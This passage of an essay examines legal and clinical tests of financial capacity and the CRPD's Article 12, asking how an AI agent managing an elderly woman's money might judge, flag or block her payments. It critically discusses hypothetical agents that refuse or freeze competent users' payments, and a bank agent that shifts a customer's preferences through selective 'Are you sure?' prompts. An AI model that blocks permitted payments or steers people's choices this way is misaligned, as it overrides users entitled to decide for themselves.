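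An English court presumes that Ruth can decide about the roofer. Anyone who says she can't has to prove it on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. An AI agent could easily reverse this burden of proof by quizzing her about transfer fraud before every large payment and refusing to pay until she answered correctly.

The Act also forbids anyone to treat Ruth as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her, without success. Those steps might include larger print, a quieter room, a diagram, or a conversation in the morning if she is clearest then. If an agent shows her a paragraph of banking jargon on a phone and she can't follow it, the most likely reason is that the paragraph is hard to understand.

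The Act forbids treating people as unable to decide "merely because" their decision is unwise, but an unwise decision can still be a reason to investigate further. According to the Act's official Code of Practice, this may be needed when someone repeatedly makes unwise decisions that expose them to serious harm or exploitation, or makes a choice that is obviously irrational or out of character. Ruth's $9,000 payment could therefore justify a conversation with her, but any judgment about her capacity would depend on how that conversation goes.

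Section 3 lists what she must be able to do. She is unable to make the decision if she can't do any one of these:

1. Understand the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of paying, not paying and putting off the decision.
2. Retain that information. A short time is enough, so forgetting the conversation by evening doesn't count against her.
3. Use or weigh the information in making the decision.
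4. Communicate the decision by any means, such as talking, signing or squeezing someone's hand.

For the roofing payment, the relevant information would include that it would leave $1,400, that a transfer is hard to reverse and that the email might be fake. Courts require a person to understand only the important points, so Ruth doesn't need to know how banks settle transfers.

The third ability, weighing information, causes the most trouble. Suppose Ruth can repeat the warning about fake emails but says the roofer sounded honest and she wants to pay him. She may have failed to weigh the warning, or she may have weighed it and trusted her own impression more. An assessor who thinks the payment is foolish will be inclined to say she failed. An assessor can therefore apply the outcome approach while calling it a functional test, and I don't think the wording of the Act can prevent this.

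Experienced assessors also disagree. In 1997, Daniel Marson and colleagues reported on five physicians who watched videotaped interviews and judged whether older people had the capacity to consent to medical treatment. The physicians agreed 98% of the time about healthy people, but only 56% of the time about people with mild Alzheimer's disease, which was little better than chance. Judging capacity to make financial decisions is probably not much easier.

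Section 2 of the Act separately requires that Ruth's inability to decide be caused by an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, her mind or brain. The disturbance can be temporary, as with concussion or drunkenness. But if she can't weigh the payment because her nephew is shouting at her, or can't follow the loan because nobody taught her about interest, she doesn't lack capacity under the Act, even if she needs a lot of help.

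Judges don't often examine this link closely. The *Mental Capacity Report* for April 2026, a bulletin from the London barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, describes one case as rare because the judge considered in detail both the causal link and whether what was essentially a low IQ could count as an impairment at all. An AI agent would be badly placed to do the same, because bank records might show that Ruth has become careless but not why.

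Most fraud victims would pass the test because they can understand and weigh information, but the fraudster has given them false information. Some laws therefore let banks hold suspicious payments without any finding about the customer's capacity.

### Two American versions

American assessors often start from a list of four abilities that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out in 1988 for patients deciding about treatment. The patient must be able to express a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to their own situation, and reason with it. *The WALLET Study*, which concerns early memory loss and personal finance, applies the same list to financial decisions.

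Three of the four closely match the English list. The exception is *appreciation*. Ruth might explain accurately how criminals impersonate roofers but insist that no criminal could ever email her, because her late husband screens her post. She understands the risk in general but can't apply it to herself. An English assessor would probably reach the same result by finding that she couldn't use or weigh the information, but Appelbaum and Grisso's term identifies the problem more precisely. The term could also be applied too widely, since plenty of people with nothing wrong with them believe they are too sharp to be cheated.

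The 2017 uniform act, under which Ruth's son petitioned, does not require a diagnosis or an impairment.

| Test | Abilities it examines | Must an impairment be the cause? | What the finding covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental Capacity Act 2005 | Understanding, retaining, using or weighing, communicating | Yes | A particular matter at a particular time |
| Appelbaum and Grisso | Expressing a choice, understanding, appreciating, reasoning | No, the list describes abilities only | One decision, originally about treatment |
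| 2017 uniform act | Receiving and evaluating information, making or communicating decisions | No | Managing property, wholly or in part |

An AI agent deciding how to respond to one instruction faces a question of the first two kinds. The uniform act's test is broader, covering a person's ability to manage property in general. Someone who manages property badly, forgetting bills and losing statements, can still be able to decide whether to pay a particular roofer.

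### Ruth's budget and the roofer's loan

Suppose the roofer turns out to be genuine and offers to lend Ruth the $9,000. She would repay $150 a month for ten years, with her house as security.

Ruth has kept a household budget in a notebook for fifty years. Her pension brings in $2,000 a month, her bills come to $1,650, and she can say without checking the notebook that she has $350 left. She notices when the water company overcharges her. She clearly has the capacity to run this budget.

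Ruth decides on the loan because $150 is less than $350. When her sister points out that she would repay $18,000 in total, Ruth says the roof costs $9,000. When her sister asks what happens if she stops paying, Ruth says the roofer will have to come and take his tiles back. Her sister tries again with a drawing of the house and a pile of coins, and gets the same answers. If an impairment explains these answers, Ruth probably lacks capacity to take out the loan that afternoon, even though she can budget for the repayments better than most people.

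The finding would soon be out of date. Ruth may have been tired, or had an infection, which can cause severe but temporary confusion in older people. If she explains the next morning that she could lose the house by missing payments, and still wants the loan because the rain is coming in, she is able to decide, and the decision is hers. If an AI agent had stored "cannot assess loans" in her profile the previous afternoon, that entry would no longer be true.

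Choosing who should help is a separate decision too, and often an easier one. In Britain, a government department can appoint someone to handle the benefits of a claimant who is "unable for the time being to act". As 39 Essex Chambers points out, that claimant may still have the mental capacity to decide to pay someone to manage those benefits. Ruth might be unable to judge the loan but able to say that she wants her sister, not her son, to go through it with her.

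### Marson's test of money skills

Psychologists have built standard tests so that the result depends less on who is asking the questions. The best known is the Financial Capacity Instrument. *Assessing Financial Capacity in Patients With Alzheimer Disease* (Marson, Sawrie and colleagues, 2000) reports a trial of it with 23 healthy older people, 30 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 20 with moderate Alzheimer's. The test takes 30 to 50 minutes and has 14 tasks, such as counting coins, buying three items and checking the change, writing a cheque, reading a bank statement, spotting the risk in a fraudulent letter and choosing an investment. The tasks fall into six areas of financial activity, and the person gets a separate result in each.

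Ability varied by task, as it did for Ruth. Among people with mild Alzheimer's disease, 53% counted as capable in basic money skills, 47% in financial concepts and in cash transactions, 27% in handling a chequebook and in handling a bank statement, and 13% in financial judgement. Among those with moderate disease, at least 90% were incapable in each area. A person's financial abilities are therefore much easier to predict from a diagnosis of moderate Alzheimer's than from a diagnosis of mild Alzheimer's.

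People with mild Alzheimer's did about as well as healthy people at spotting the fraudulent letter, but much worse at the investment decision, where they averaged 13 out of 27, compared with 21 for healthy people. The fraud result is weak evidence that people with early dementia can still detect scams, because that task had the least stable scores in the test. When 17 participants took it again about three weeks later, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.5, and Marson and colleagues rewrote the questions.

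The labels "capable" and "incapable" are also less firm than they sound. The researchers called someone incapable in an area if their score fell more than 2.5 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out a group's scores are) below the healthy group's average. In basic money skills, the healthy group averaged 77.9 out of 79, with very little spread. By my arithmetic, the cutoff was about 73. Someone could name and count most of the coins correctly and still score below that, and 30% of those with mild Alzheimer's scored below it. They did worse than 23 healthy people, who also had more schooling, but the test didn't show that they were unable to buy groceries.

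The test is otherwise fairly consistent. Two scorers usually gave identical marks, and most tasks gave similar results on a second attempt. But the study didn't compare its labels with a court's or a clinician's finding about each person, so it doesn't show how often the labels are wrong.

Later studies used the test on people with mild cognitive impairment, whose memory or thinking has declined more than normal ageing explains but who don't have dementia. The largest of the three listed in the review *Mild cognitive impairment and deficits in instrumental activities of daily living* compared 113 such people with 85 healthy ones and found that the impaired group scored about one standard deviation lower on average. That is a large difference, but the two groups' scores still overlap a lot. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a similar spread, roughly 15% of healthy people would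 score below the average person with impairment.

### Lichtenberg's scales for actual decisions

Marson's test uses invented purchases and a made-up bank statement. The psychologist Peter Lichtenberg thought it measured the wrong thing for legal purposes. *Conceptual and empirical approaches to financial decision making* (2017) argues that legal standards turn mainly on whether someone can make an informed decision, and introduces a scale for judging a real decision the person is making.

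Lichtenberg's full rating scale has 56 questions. They cover the four abilities on Appelbaum and Grisso's list and the person's circumstances: how well they know their own finances, whether they are anxious or lonely, and whether someone may be exploiting or pressuring them. A shorter screening version includes questions about whose idea the transaction was, who benefits most and how much risk it carries. These questions suit Ruth's decision about her roof better than a test with coins, because a woman who handles cash well might still answer that the work was the idea of a man who rang on Tuesday.

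The evidence that the scales work is modest. In *The LFDSS Detects High-Risk Financial Decision-Making in Cognitively Vulnerable Older Adults*, Campbell and Lichtenberg (2019) gave the short version to 73 healthy people and 45 with cognitive impairment. Those with impairment were more likely to score five or more, the cut-off for high risk. The difference was statistically significant, but the figures imply a correlation of only about 0.2 between impairment and a high-risk score. The correlation is low partly because the scale is designed to detect risky decisions, which healthy people also make. A high score is therefore weak evidence of impairment.

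In *Cross-Validation of the Lichtenberg Financial Decision Rating Scale*, Flores and Lichtenberg (2022) tested the scale's long version on 95 older people. Total scores were related to executive functioning, the mental skills people use to plan and to switch between tasks, as one would hope. They were also related to being female. Perhaps fraudsters target women more, or the women in this sample had less experience with money. Until somebody knows why, it would be unwise to let software restrict a woman's account based on her score.

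Neither instrument can simply be moved onto a phone. According to *A scoping review of financial decision-making measures in midlife and beyond*, examiners give 74% of such tests in person and 15.6% remotely. An examiner in the room can see that Ruth is wearing the wrong glasses or that her nephew is answering for her. An AI agent that asked the same questions by text would be giving a different test, and researchers would have to establish that test's accuracy from scratch.

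### What an agent could learn from the accounts

An AI agent would have some evidence that examiners lack, including years of real payments. Those payments can contain early signs of dementia. *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas et al., 2021) linked credit records to the medical claims of 81,364 older Americans who lived alone. People who later received a dementia diagnosis were missing slightly more payments six years before it. From two and a half years before diagnosis, they were also more likely to have subprime credit scores, which lenders associate with a high risk of default. The study did not find the same pattern before other conditions, such as arthritis or a hip fracture.

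In *The Financial Consequences of Undiagnosed Memory Disorders*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Gresenz and colleagues (2024) found that people in the year before diagnosis were about a third more likely to be behind on their credit cards than before the disease, and about a sixth more likely to be behind on a mortgage. The first problems appeared around five years before diagnosis. Formal tests of money skills may also give early warning. In *The FCI‐SF predicts Alzheimer's disease related cognitive changes*, Zak, Schlickmann and colleagues (2025) report that scores on a short form of Marson's test predict later decline in people who showed no impairment on standard measures.

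These studies offer little support for an agent that detects dementia from missed bills. Six years before diagnosis, 7.7% of the people who would develop dementia were missing payments, against 7.3% of similar people who wouldn't. Just after diagnosis, the figures were 7.9% and 6.9%, so a missed payment was still only about 1.14 times as common among people with dementia. If an agent initially assumed a 2% chance that Ruth was impaired, one missed payment should raise that to about 2.3%. Most people who miss a payment are short of money, ill, travelling or disorganised.

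A detailed record could reveal more than a credit file, such as Ruth paying the same bill twice in a week, buying a third vacuum cleaner, or asking for her balance six times in an afternoon. A change from her own long-standing habits should be more informative than a comparison with strangers. This is plausible, but it needs testing on people whose capacity has been independently assessed. Missed bills are the best-known sign, but Ruth won't miss any once the agent pays them for her, so the evidence that Nicholas and colleagues found will disappear from her record.

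Conversation looks more promising because it is closer to a functional test. The agent could ask Ruth to explain the roofing loan in her own words and to say what would happen if she stopped paying. It could ask about a real decision, at home, on several different days, which is better than a single appointment in a clinic. But a fraudster on the phone might be telling her what to type, or she might answer badly because she is annoyed at being questioned about her own money. The agent also couldn't tell from her answers whether an impairment is responsible for any difficulty she has with the decision.

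### Can a language model judge the answers?

Direct evidence about language models assessing financial capacity is scarce. The nearest recent study, *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska et al., 2026), concerns disability. It gave fictional case descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each had to rate how well the person functioned, then answer whether the person needed constant or long-term help because they couldn't live independently. The questions came from Polish boards that decide who qualifies for support, sometimes after less than ten minutes with the person.

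The researchers found no significant relationship between the two answers in either group, although one would expect less support for people who function better. With so few participants, they could have missed a weak relationship, but the result is still troubling because the rating was presumably meant to inform the decision.

The physicians and psychologists rated functioning about equally, but the psychologists granted support in an average of 5.35 cases out of ten and the physicians in 3.67. Interviews suggested that the difference came from how they interpreted the legal test, which is whether people can meet their "basic life needs". Most physicians took this to mean eating, washing, dressing and getting about, while most psychologists also included communication and relationships. The language models mostly used the physicians' meaning and granted support about as often as the physicians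 did.

Financial capacity has the same kind of gap, because it is unclear how much Ruth must understand about a loan before she understands "the relevant information". A strict model would find many more people incapable than a lenient one, and both could apply their own standards correctly. A better model might be more consistent than the ones in this study, but that wouldn't settle which standard to use. That choice belongs to legislators and courts, and an AI company that leaves it to training is still making the choice without disclosing it.

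The models also scored much higher than the experts on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, the willingness to admit that one might be wrong. The models' scores were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were. Wodziński and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire reflects training to sound modest. If so, when an agent tells Ruth it may be wrong about her capacity, she learns nothing about how often it is wrong.

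### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a company nevertheless builds a screening system that reads accounts and conversations to flag users whose decision-making may be impaired. The numbers here are hypothetical, and generous compared with the studies above. The system flags 80% of impaired users (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its *specificity*). Two percent of the company's users are impaired.

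Take 10,000 users. Two hundred are impaired, and the system flags 160 of them and misses 40. The other 9,800 are fine, but the system flags 10% of them as well, which makes 980. It has now flagged 1,140 people, and 160 of those are impaired:

(0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.016 ÷ 0.114 ≈ 14%

About six in seven flags are false alarms, even though the system isn't especially inaccurate, because unimpaired users outnumber impaired ones 49 to 1.

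The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on who uses the product. If 20% of users were impaired, as might be true of a service for people in their late eighties, about two-thirds of the same system's flags would be correct. With 2% of users impaired, raising the specificity to 99% would make 62% of flags correct. Keeping the original specificity but giving everyone flagged a second, equally accurate test would bring the figure to 57% if the two tests' errors were unrelated. The errors would probably be related, though, because whatever caused a wrong result on the first test, such as a bereavement or poor English, may well cause one on the second.

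An agent would also run its check more than once. If it screened everybody monthly and each month's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 72% of unimpaired users at least once within a year. In practice, it would tend to flag the same people repeatedly, which would affect fewer users but make those users miserable.

A correct flag shows only that someone is impaired, and Ruth could be impaired and still able to decide about this payment. In the Hong Kong study, psychiatrists found that slightly under half of people with mild Alzheimer's disease were unable to make everyday money decisions. If that proportion held for the 160, about 75 of the 1,140 people flagged (less than 7%) would lack capacity for such decisions. This figure is only a rough guide, because the Hong Kong patients had very little schooling and the decisions were simple.

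An agent that automatically blocked payments after a flag would therefore override around a thousand people who could decide for themselves to stop 75 who couldn't, and some of those 75 would have been making good payments. English law requires that incapacity be more likely than not, and the US uniform act requires clear and convincing evidence. A 7% or 14% chance falls far short of both standards. People put up with banks' fraud systems, which also raise mostly false alarms, but those alerts are about a payment, and the customer can usually clear one by confirming who they are. If the alert is about Ruth's mind, her own confirmation is also in doubt, so she has no obvious way to clear it.

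The same flag may still be a good enough reason to offer help. If a flagged user has a 14% chance of being impaired, an offer is worthwhile on average when the good it does an impaired user is more than about six times the harm it does an unimpaired one. A sentence suggesting that Ruth ring the roofer on a number she has found herself easily meets this condition, because it takes an unimpaired user a few seconds and might save an impaired one $9,000. Freezing an account is much harder to justify, because it can lead to a bounced mortgage payment.

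An English solicitor who notices warning signs can likewise offer support, such as explaining something again, without first diagnosing the client. In a 2026 case described by 39 Essex Chambers, a law firm's early notes recorded that a divorce client had mental health issues and would need a good deal of support. A psychiatrist later found that she had paranoid psychosis, and the family court declared her unable to conduct the case. By then the firm had charged her £113,963, after estimating £43,500. The Court of Appeal held that the Legal Ombudsman could reasonably ask whether the firm should have considered getting her help, for example from a relative, even when she might still have had capacity.

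Ruth must be able to refuse the offer, and it needn't mention her mind. The agent could say, "This payment is hard to reverse. Would you like to go through it first?" That would also be useful to a tired forty-year-old. But if the agent messages her sister because of a flag, it passes on a suspicion about Ruth's mental state that is false six times in seven, and her sister may believe it for years.

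## Article 12 and the person's will and preferences

If an assessor finds that Ruth can't weigh up the roofing loan, English law lets someone else make that decision for her. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities may forbid this. The treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2006, came into force in May 2008. On the strictest reading of the article, a poor result on a capacity test could justify offering Ruth more help but never taking the decision away from her. Governments and scholars still disagree about whether that reading is right.

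The article has five paragraphs:

1. Disabled people have the right to recognition everywhere as persons before the law. A country that refused to register a disabled child's birth would breach this paragraph.
2. They have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, in every area of life.
3. States must give them access to the support they may need to exercise it.
4. States must provide safeguards against abuse. Any measure relating to the exercise of legal capacity must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences", be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, fit the person's circumstances and last the shortest time possible. An independent authority or court must review it regularly.
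5. States must ensure that disabled people have an equal right to own and inherit property, to control their own financial affairs, and to get bank loans, mortgages and other credit. States must also ensure that nobody arbitrarily deprives them of their property.

### Control of one's own money

*Article 12 CRPD*, a legal commentary (Series and Nilsson, 2018), reports that paragraph 5 hardly changed after the first draft of January 2004. The delegates argued mainly about whether a right to own money included a right to manage it. Some governments, including Norway, Libya and Syria, thought the law should be able to limit how people manage their money when certain conditions severely affect their decision-making. Disability organisations replied that voluntary support could address this difficulty. The final text gives disabled people an "equal right" to control their finances and leaves open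 whether a state may ever restrict that right.

Paragraph 5 allows states to limit this equal right as long as the rules are the same for everyone. For example, states may tax inheritances and restrict what bankrupt people can do, but they may not stop disabled people from inheriting land.

Guardianship over money is harder to classify, because it mostly affects disabled people even where the law doesn't mention disability. Series and Nilsson argue that such a system is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, and does no more harm than the benefit justifies. A system fails this test if it doesn't prevent the losses it exists to prevent, or if voluntary support would protect people equally well. US states would struggle to show that guardianship prevents losses, since nobody knows how often their guardians steal.

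The commentary gives the example of a woman who wants to spend her rent money on other things but also wants to stay in her flat. If talking to her doesn't resolve this, the state can respect her choice and risk her eviction, or it can let someone else pay the landlord from her income. Series and Nilsson don't think the convention settles which is right, but they doubt that a state can let other tenants gamble with their homes because it values freedom, then deny disabled tenants that freedom to protect their homes.

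The same reasoning would apply to Ruth's bank. The bank would treat Ruth like everybody else if it delayed every customer's first transfer of more than $5,000 to a new payee by a day, but not if it delayed only the transfers of customers with a dementia diagnosis. Even the general rule might burden disabled customers more, such as those who need a helper present each time they log in, and the bank would then need a good justification for it.

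Paragraph 5 entitles Ruth to have her loan application judged on the same basis as anyone else's, though not to the loan itself. Some lenders reject disabled applicants without looking at their individual circumstances. States must act against this and make banks adapt their services within reason, for instance by explaining loans in Braille or plain language. Some conditions do make reckless borrowing more likely, which may worry a lender. A guarantor, who promises to repay if the borrower can't, would reassure the lender and leave the borrower in control, but many disabled people would find it difficult to get one.

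### Why the committee rejects capacity tests

The strict reading of Article 12 comes mainly from *General comment No. 1 (2014)* by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The committee is a body of independent experts, and its general comments are published interpretations of articles. They are influential but not legally binding.

Some laws let disabled people own a house but don't recognise their decision to sell it. In the committee's view, the standing to hold rights can't be separated from the power to act on them, and everyone has both because they are human. It compares disabled people with women, who in many countries used to lose legal capacity when they married.

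The committee accepts that some people have much weaker decision-making skills than others, but denies that this justifies taking away anyone's legal capacity. It rejects even the functional test, on the grounds that it presupposes that the inner workings of the mind can be assessed accurately and that states apply it in a discriminatory way.

Some evidence supports the first reason, such as physicians' frequent disagreements about people with mild Alzheimer's disease. But the legal scholar John Dawson, as Series and Nilsson report, points out that criminal courts also have to decide what was in someone's mind. Unless the committee wants to end that practice too, the difficulty of the task is a reason to require high standards of proof, not to abandon the test.

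The charge that functional tests discriminate is harder to answer. A healthy forty-year-old can spend his savings on a boat without being tested. Disabled people's choices come under scrutiny more often, partly because of prejudice and partly because the carers and doctors they rely on see those choices and can start proceedings. Defenders of the tests reply that they also apply to anyone who is feverish or drunk, but a drunk man loses his say for one night, whereas the committee is worried about people who lose it for years. Even if everyone were tested, people with cognitive disabilities would fail more often because the tests measure the abilities their impairments affect, so defenders have to justify the unequal results.

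Series and Nilsson treat testing every adult before every decision as unworkable. Software could make it workable, since an AI agent could question all its users before each large payment. That would end the unequal scrutiny, but the results would still be unequal, and millions of people would have to take a test that no court had ordered.

The committee wants to replace capacity tests with support that never amounts to deciding for the person. The person can refuse, change or end the support at any time, and access to it must not depend on a capacity assessment. The support must also leave room for the person to take risks and make mistakes. If Ruth's sister explains the loan three times and Ruth still wants it, her sister has done her job, and Ruth can sign.

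### From "and" to "or"

The committee wants states to abolish substitute decision-making, not merely to offer support alongside it, so a great deal depends on what counts as substitution. The 2014 comment describes systems with three marks:

1. The law removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision.
2. Someone other than the person can appoint the substitute, even against the person's will.
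3. The substitute decides by what they believe to be the person's objective best interests, not by the person's own will and preferences.

The original text joined these marks with "and", so a system seemed to count as substitution only if it had all three. Under the 2017 uniform act in the United States, a conservator must normally make the decision that Ruth would have made. A government with a similar law could have argued that the law lacked the third mark and so involved no substitution.

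The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum*, a one-paragraph correction issued on 26 January 2018, replaced "and" with "or" in the definition of substitute decision-making regimes. A regime now meets the definition if it has any one of the listed characteristics.

| Arrangement | Legal capacity removed? | Others can appoint the substitute? | Decides by best interests? | Substitution with "and"? | Substitution with "or"? |
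|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian who must follow best interests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conservator under the 2017 uniform act | Yes | Yes | Only as an exception | Arguably not | Yes |
| English carer acting for someone who lacks capacity | Yes, for that decision | No, nobody appoints the carer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative who follows the likely wishes of a person in a coma, and whom nobody imposed against her will | No | No | No | No | No |

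Series and Nilsson call the original "and" a typing error, and an important one because of cases like the English carer's. But informed readers had taken it literally. Six weeks before the correction, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities* (2017) summarised the definition as combining all three features. Catalina Devandas Aguilar, who wrote the report, was the UN's independent expert on the subject and firmly supported abolition.

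The definition is about legal systems, so it fits an AI agent only by analogy. Suppose an agent blocks Ruth's payment because it calculates that she would be better off keeping the money. Ruth chose the agent herself, and no court has restricted her legal capacity, so the first two marks are missing. That would have been enough to answer the charge of substitution if the definition joined its marks with "and", but with "or" a single mark is sufficient, and the agent still decided by her best interests.

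### What the terms mean

*Legal capacity* (Buchanan and Uldry, 2024), a report for the European Disability Forum, defines best interests as what someone else considers most appropriate for a person, whatever that person wants. This definition is a little unfair to English law, which requires the decision-maker to consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. But under a best-interests standard, other considerations can outweigh those wishes.

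The convention doesn't define "will" or "preferences". Buchanan and Uldry treat them as a single idea, what a person wishes at the moment or for the future. The psychiatrist George Szmukler distinguishes a person's will, which rests on deeply held values that are reasonably stable and coherent, from a preference, which is a present desire, however strong. A man who has been a vegetarian for forty years and suddenly wants a sausage has a preference that conflicts with his will.

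When nobody can work out what a person wants, even after a serious effort, the committee requires the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgment about best interests. The UN Human Rights Council report explains this as finding out what the person would have wanted, using their past statements, values and actions, and any gestures or sounds they make now.

A conservator applying substituted judgment under the 2017 act would look at much the same evidence, but the act sometimes lets the conservator decide based on the person's best interests instead, which the committee never allows for adults.

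### Why the best interpretation may not be the most accurate

Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, argues that the best interpretation of a person's wishes, such as Ruth's, is not simply the most accurate one, because people's preferences often change while somebody is asking about them. In one of his examples, a man doesn't know what he wants to eat until his friend remarks that they haven't had fish for a long time. The man then wants fish. This desire formed during the conversation and was not already there for his friend to uncover.

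This influence can also be abusive. Skowron describes a carer who asks "are you really sure that you want to do that?" whenever a person shows some independence, but never when they do something that makes them more dependent. After enough of this, the person may stop wanting independence. The carer could then accurately report that the person doesn't want it, and so would pass a test based on accuracy alone.

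An AI agent could do the same on a larger scale. Suppose a bank's agent asks Ruth "Are you sure?" each time she moves savings to a competitor, but never when she leaves them in an account that pays no interest. After a year she gives up moving them. The agent's record that Ruth prefers to leave her money alone is now correct, because the agent's questions changed her preference.

On Skowron's alternative reading, accuracy still matters, but the interpreter must also respect the person's other rights under the convention, including protection from abuse, when reaching an interpretation. A good interpreter tells people about options they hadn't considered and gives them a chance to correct mistaken assumptions. Interpreters may raise a question because of their own view of what would be good for someone, but may not use that view to decide what the person wants. If a man isn't eating, a supporter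 may press him about it, but may not declare that he "really" wants to eat regardless of what he says and does.

Skowron also thinks best interpretation applies all the time, not just when communication breaks down, because people can't understand even a simple sentence without making assumptions. If Ruth tells her agent to pay the roofer, the agent assumes that the account in the email belongs to the roofer. If there are signs that it doesn't, the agent serves her instruction better by asking her than by sending the money. This reasoning gives much less support to refusing once Ruth has heard about the risk, checked the number and confirmed the payment.

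### A present wish against a lifelong commitment

Suppose Ruth's father lost the family home at cards, and for years afterwards she refused to gamble, even on her church's raffle. Now she has dementia, and friends at a day centre have introduced her to online bingo. She loves it, and wants to spend $200 of the $350 she has left each month after bills on it. When her sister reminds her about their father, Ruth says that he was a fool and that bingo is fun.

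A best-interests decision could depend on who makes it. One assessor might approve of the company and the small stakes, while another might see the start of an addiction.

On Szmukler's definitions, Ruth's will is probably her lifelong refusal to gamble, and the bingo is a mere preference. He argues that an intervention isn't substitution if it helps a person's deeper values prevail, so stopping the bingo could count as support. The legal scholars Anna Arstein-Kerslake and Eilionóir Flynn would rely more on what a person does and says now. Their rule, as Series and Nilsson report it, is to assume, if in doubt, that a person's action is intentional, so Ruth would be allowed to play.

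When a person's wishes conflict, Skowron would first see whether they can resolve the conflict themselves. In one of his examples, Kirsty loses control when she drinks but wants to have a beer with old friends. If she talks it over with a supporter and decides not to go, it does no harm to say that she "authentically" wants to stay sober. In another example, Gary has a severe learning disability. He wants to live but is too terrified of hospitals to consider the treatment he probably needs for pneumonia. Someone else may have to choose between his two wishes, and Skowron insists that this person should admit to making the choice rather than attribute it to Gary's true self.

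Ruth is more like Kirsty. Her sister has reminded her why she had her old rule, and she has given the rule up. People without dementia quite often abandon lifelong principles, and nobody asks a court to enforce them. The bingo should go ahead because Ruth enjoys it now. It is fair to object that the disease may have changed her mind and that she might be ashamed if she could see herself, but the woman who would be ashamed is no longer there to be helped.

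The case is harder if Ruth spends $600 a month, because she would be $250 short and she also wants to keep her house. Two of her current wishes then conflict, so nobody needs to appeal to her younger self. Her sister can show her that she can't afford both and suggest a monthly limit. If Ruth refuses to choose, she is in the same position as the tenant who won't pay her rent, and Article 12 gives no clear answer.

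An AI agent that learned Ruth's habits from her bank records would tend to favour Szmukler's side, even if nobody intended it to. The records cover decades without a bet, so the bingo would look like an anomaly, as would any other change in what she wanted.

### Does the article abolish guardianship?

The convention's drafters discussed this question but didn't agree on an answer. Series and Nilsson describe a Canadian proposal that would have let an independent authority appoint a representative for someone unable to exercise legal capacity even with support. Many governments liked it. The International Disability Caucus, a coalition of disability organisations, opposed it and said support could range from zero to 100%. When the chairman asked whether 100% support amounted to substitution, the caucus replied that its goal was not to legitimise guardianship.

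Canada then suggested leaving the point out of the text. Amita Dhanda, a legal scholar who took part, compared the resulting fourth paragraph to a periscope in which each side could see what it wanted.

People who want to keep guardianship as a last resort rely on Article 12(4). Wayne Martin and colleagues argue that its requirements for regular review and the shortest possible duration seem to imply that some measures will limit a person's legal capacity. Abolitionists can reply that a supporter who interprets the wishes of somebody in a coma also needs supervision. They also point out that the drafters dropped a clause on personal representatives and a footnote that would have limited "legal capacity" in the Arabic, Chinese and Russian texts to the capacity to hold rights. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows that the governments had agreed to abolish guardianship. Dhanda, who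 favours abolition, concedes that the text doesn't prohibit substituted decision-making.

When they joined the treaty, Canada, Australia, Norway, the Netherlands, Poland, Estonia, Egypt and Singapore declared that they understood Article 12 to permit substitute decision-making, guardianship or the removal of legal capacity. The UN Human Rights Council report listed thirteen states, but it also counted declarations and reservations affecting related articles. Devandas Aguilar argued that these statements were impermissible, because treaty law forbids a state to opt out of a treaty's central purpose. Her argument works only if Article 12 forbids substitution even as a last resort, because otherwise a state that declares this understanding isn't opting out of anything.

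Medical professionals have been among the strongest critics of the general comment. In the journal Lancet Psychiatry, Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued that there must be exceptions for situations such as a coma. Supporters of the comment answer that someone else can then decide based on the best interpretation of the person's wishes, which the committee doesn't count as substitution. This would also allow Ruth's nursing home to be paid after a severe stroke. Martin and colleagues object that deciding this way is still substitution in any ordinary sense.

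The two sides are closer on this point than they sound, since both accept that another person has to decide. Series and Nilsson note that many people would prefer the law to say so openly, because a supporter who is legally responsible for a decision also owes legal duties to the person it affects. That seems right, because if Ruth's son chooses her nursing home while she is unconscious, recording it as her choice would make it harder to hold him to account.

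Dawson and Szmukler defend functional tests more generally because they can apply to everybody, disabled or not. Dawson adds that people must agree on what counts as a disadvantage before they can settle whether a law discriminates. The committee treats losing legal capacity as an obvious disadvantage, with good reason given the record of guardianship abuse. But in interviews for an EU agency, one person called guardianship "the worst thing I could imagine", while another valued being able to discuss everything with their guardian. People with dementia, perhaps the largest group that Article 12 affects in industrialised countries, seem to have had little part in the negotiations.

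The objection to Szmukler's idea of an authentic will is that it reintroduces the functional test under another name. Somebody has to judge whether Ruth's present wish reflects her real values, which again means assessing the inner workings of her mind. A relative who disapproves of bingo, for example, will find it easy to believe that the real Ruth disapproved of it too. The legal scholar Elyn Saks calls this danger "choosing selves".

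Some abolitionists would allow limited intervention. Flynn and Arstein-Kerslake would let the state step in when anyone, disabled or not, faces an imminent and serious risk to their life, health or safety. They would allow someone to stop a person from jumping off a high building, but not to force-feed anyone. Losing $9,000 to a bad roofer wouldn't meet their standard. Skowron would permit coercion in response to an imminent threat to life on two conditions. The law must treat everyone alike, and there must be a realistic prospect either of resolving a doubt about what the person wants or of the person later engaging with support and changing their mind. This could justify a short interruption, but not one that continues after the person's wishes are clear and unlikely to change.

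The committee and most governments disagree mainly about people who refuse help and clearly want to do something likely to ruin them. The committee would let them go ahead, while most governments would sometimes stop them. The governments' position prevails in practice. Buchanan and Uldry found that no EU member state fully complied with Article 12 in 2024, although some countries elsewhere, such as Costa Rica, have passed laws to end guardianship.

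### Whom the article binds

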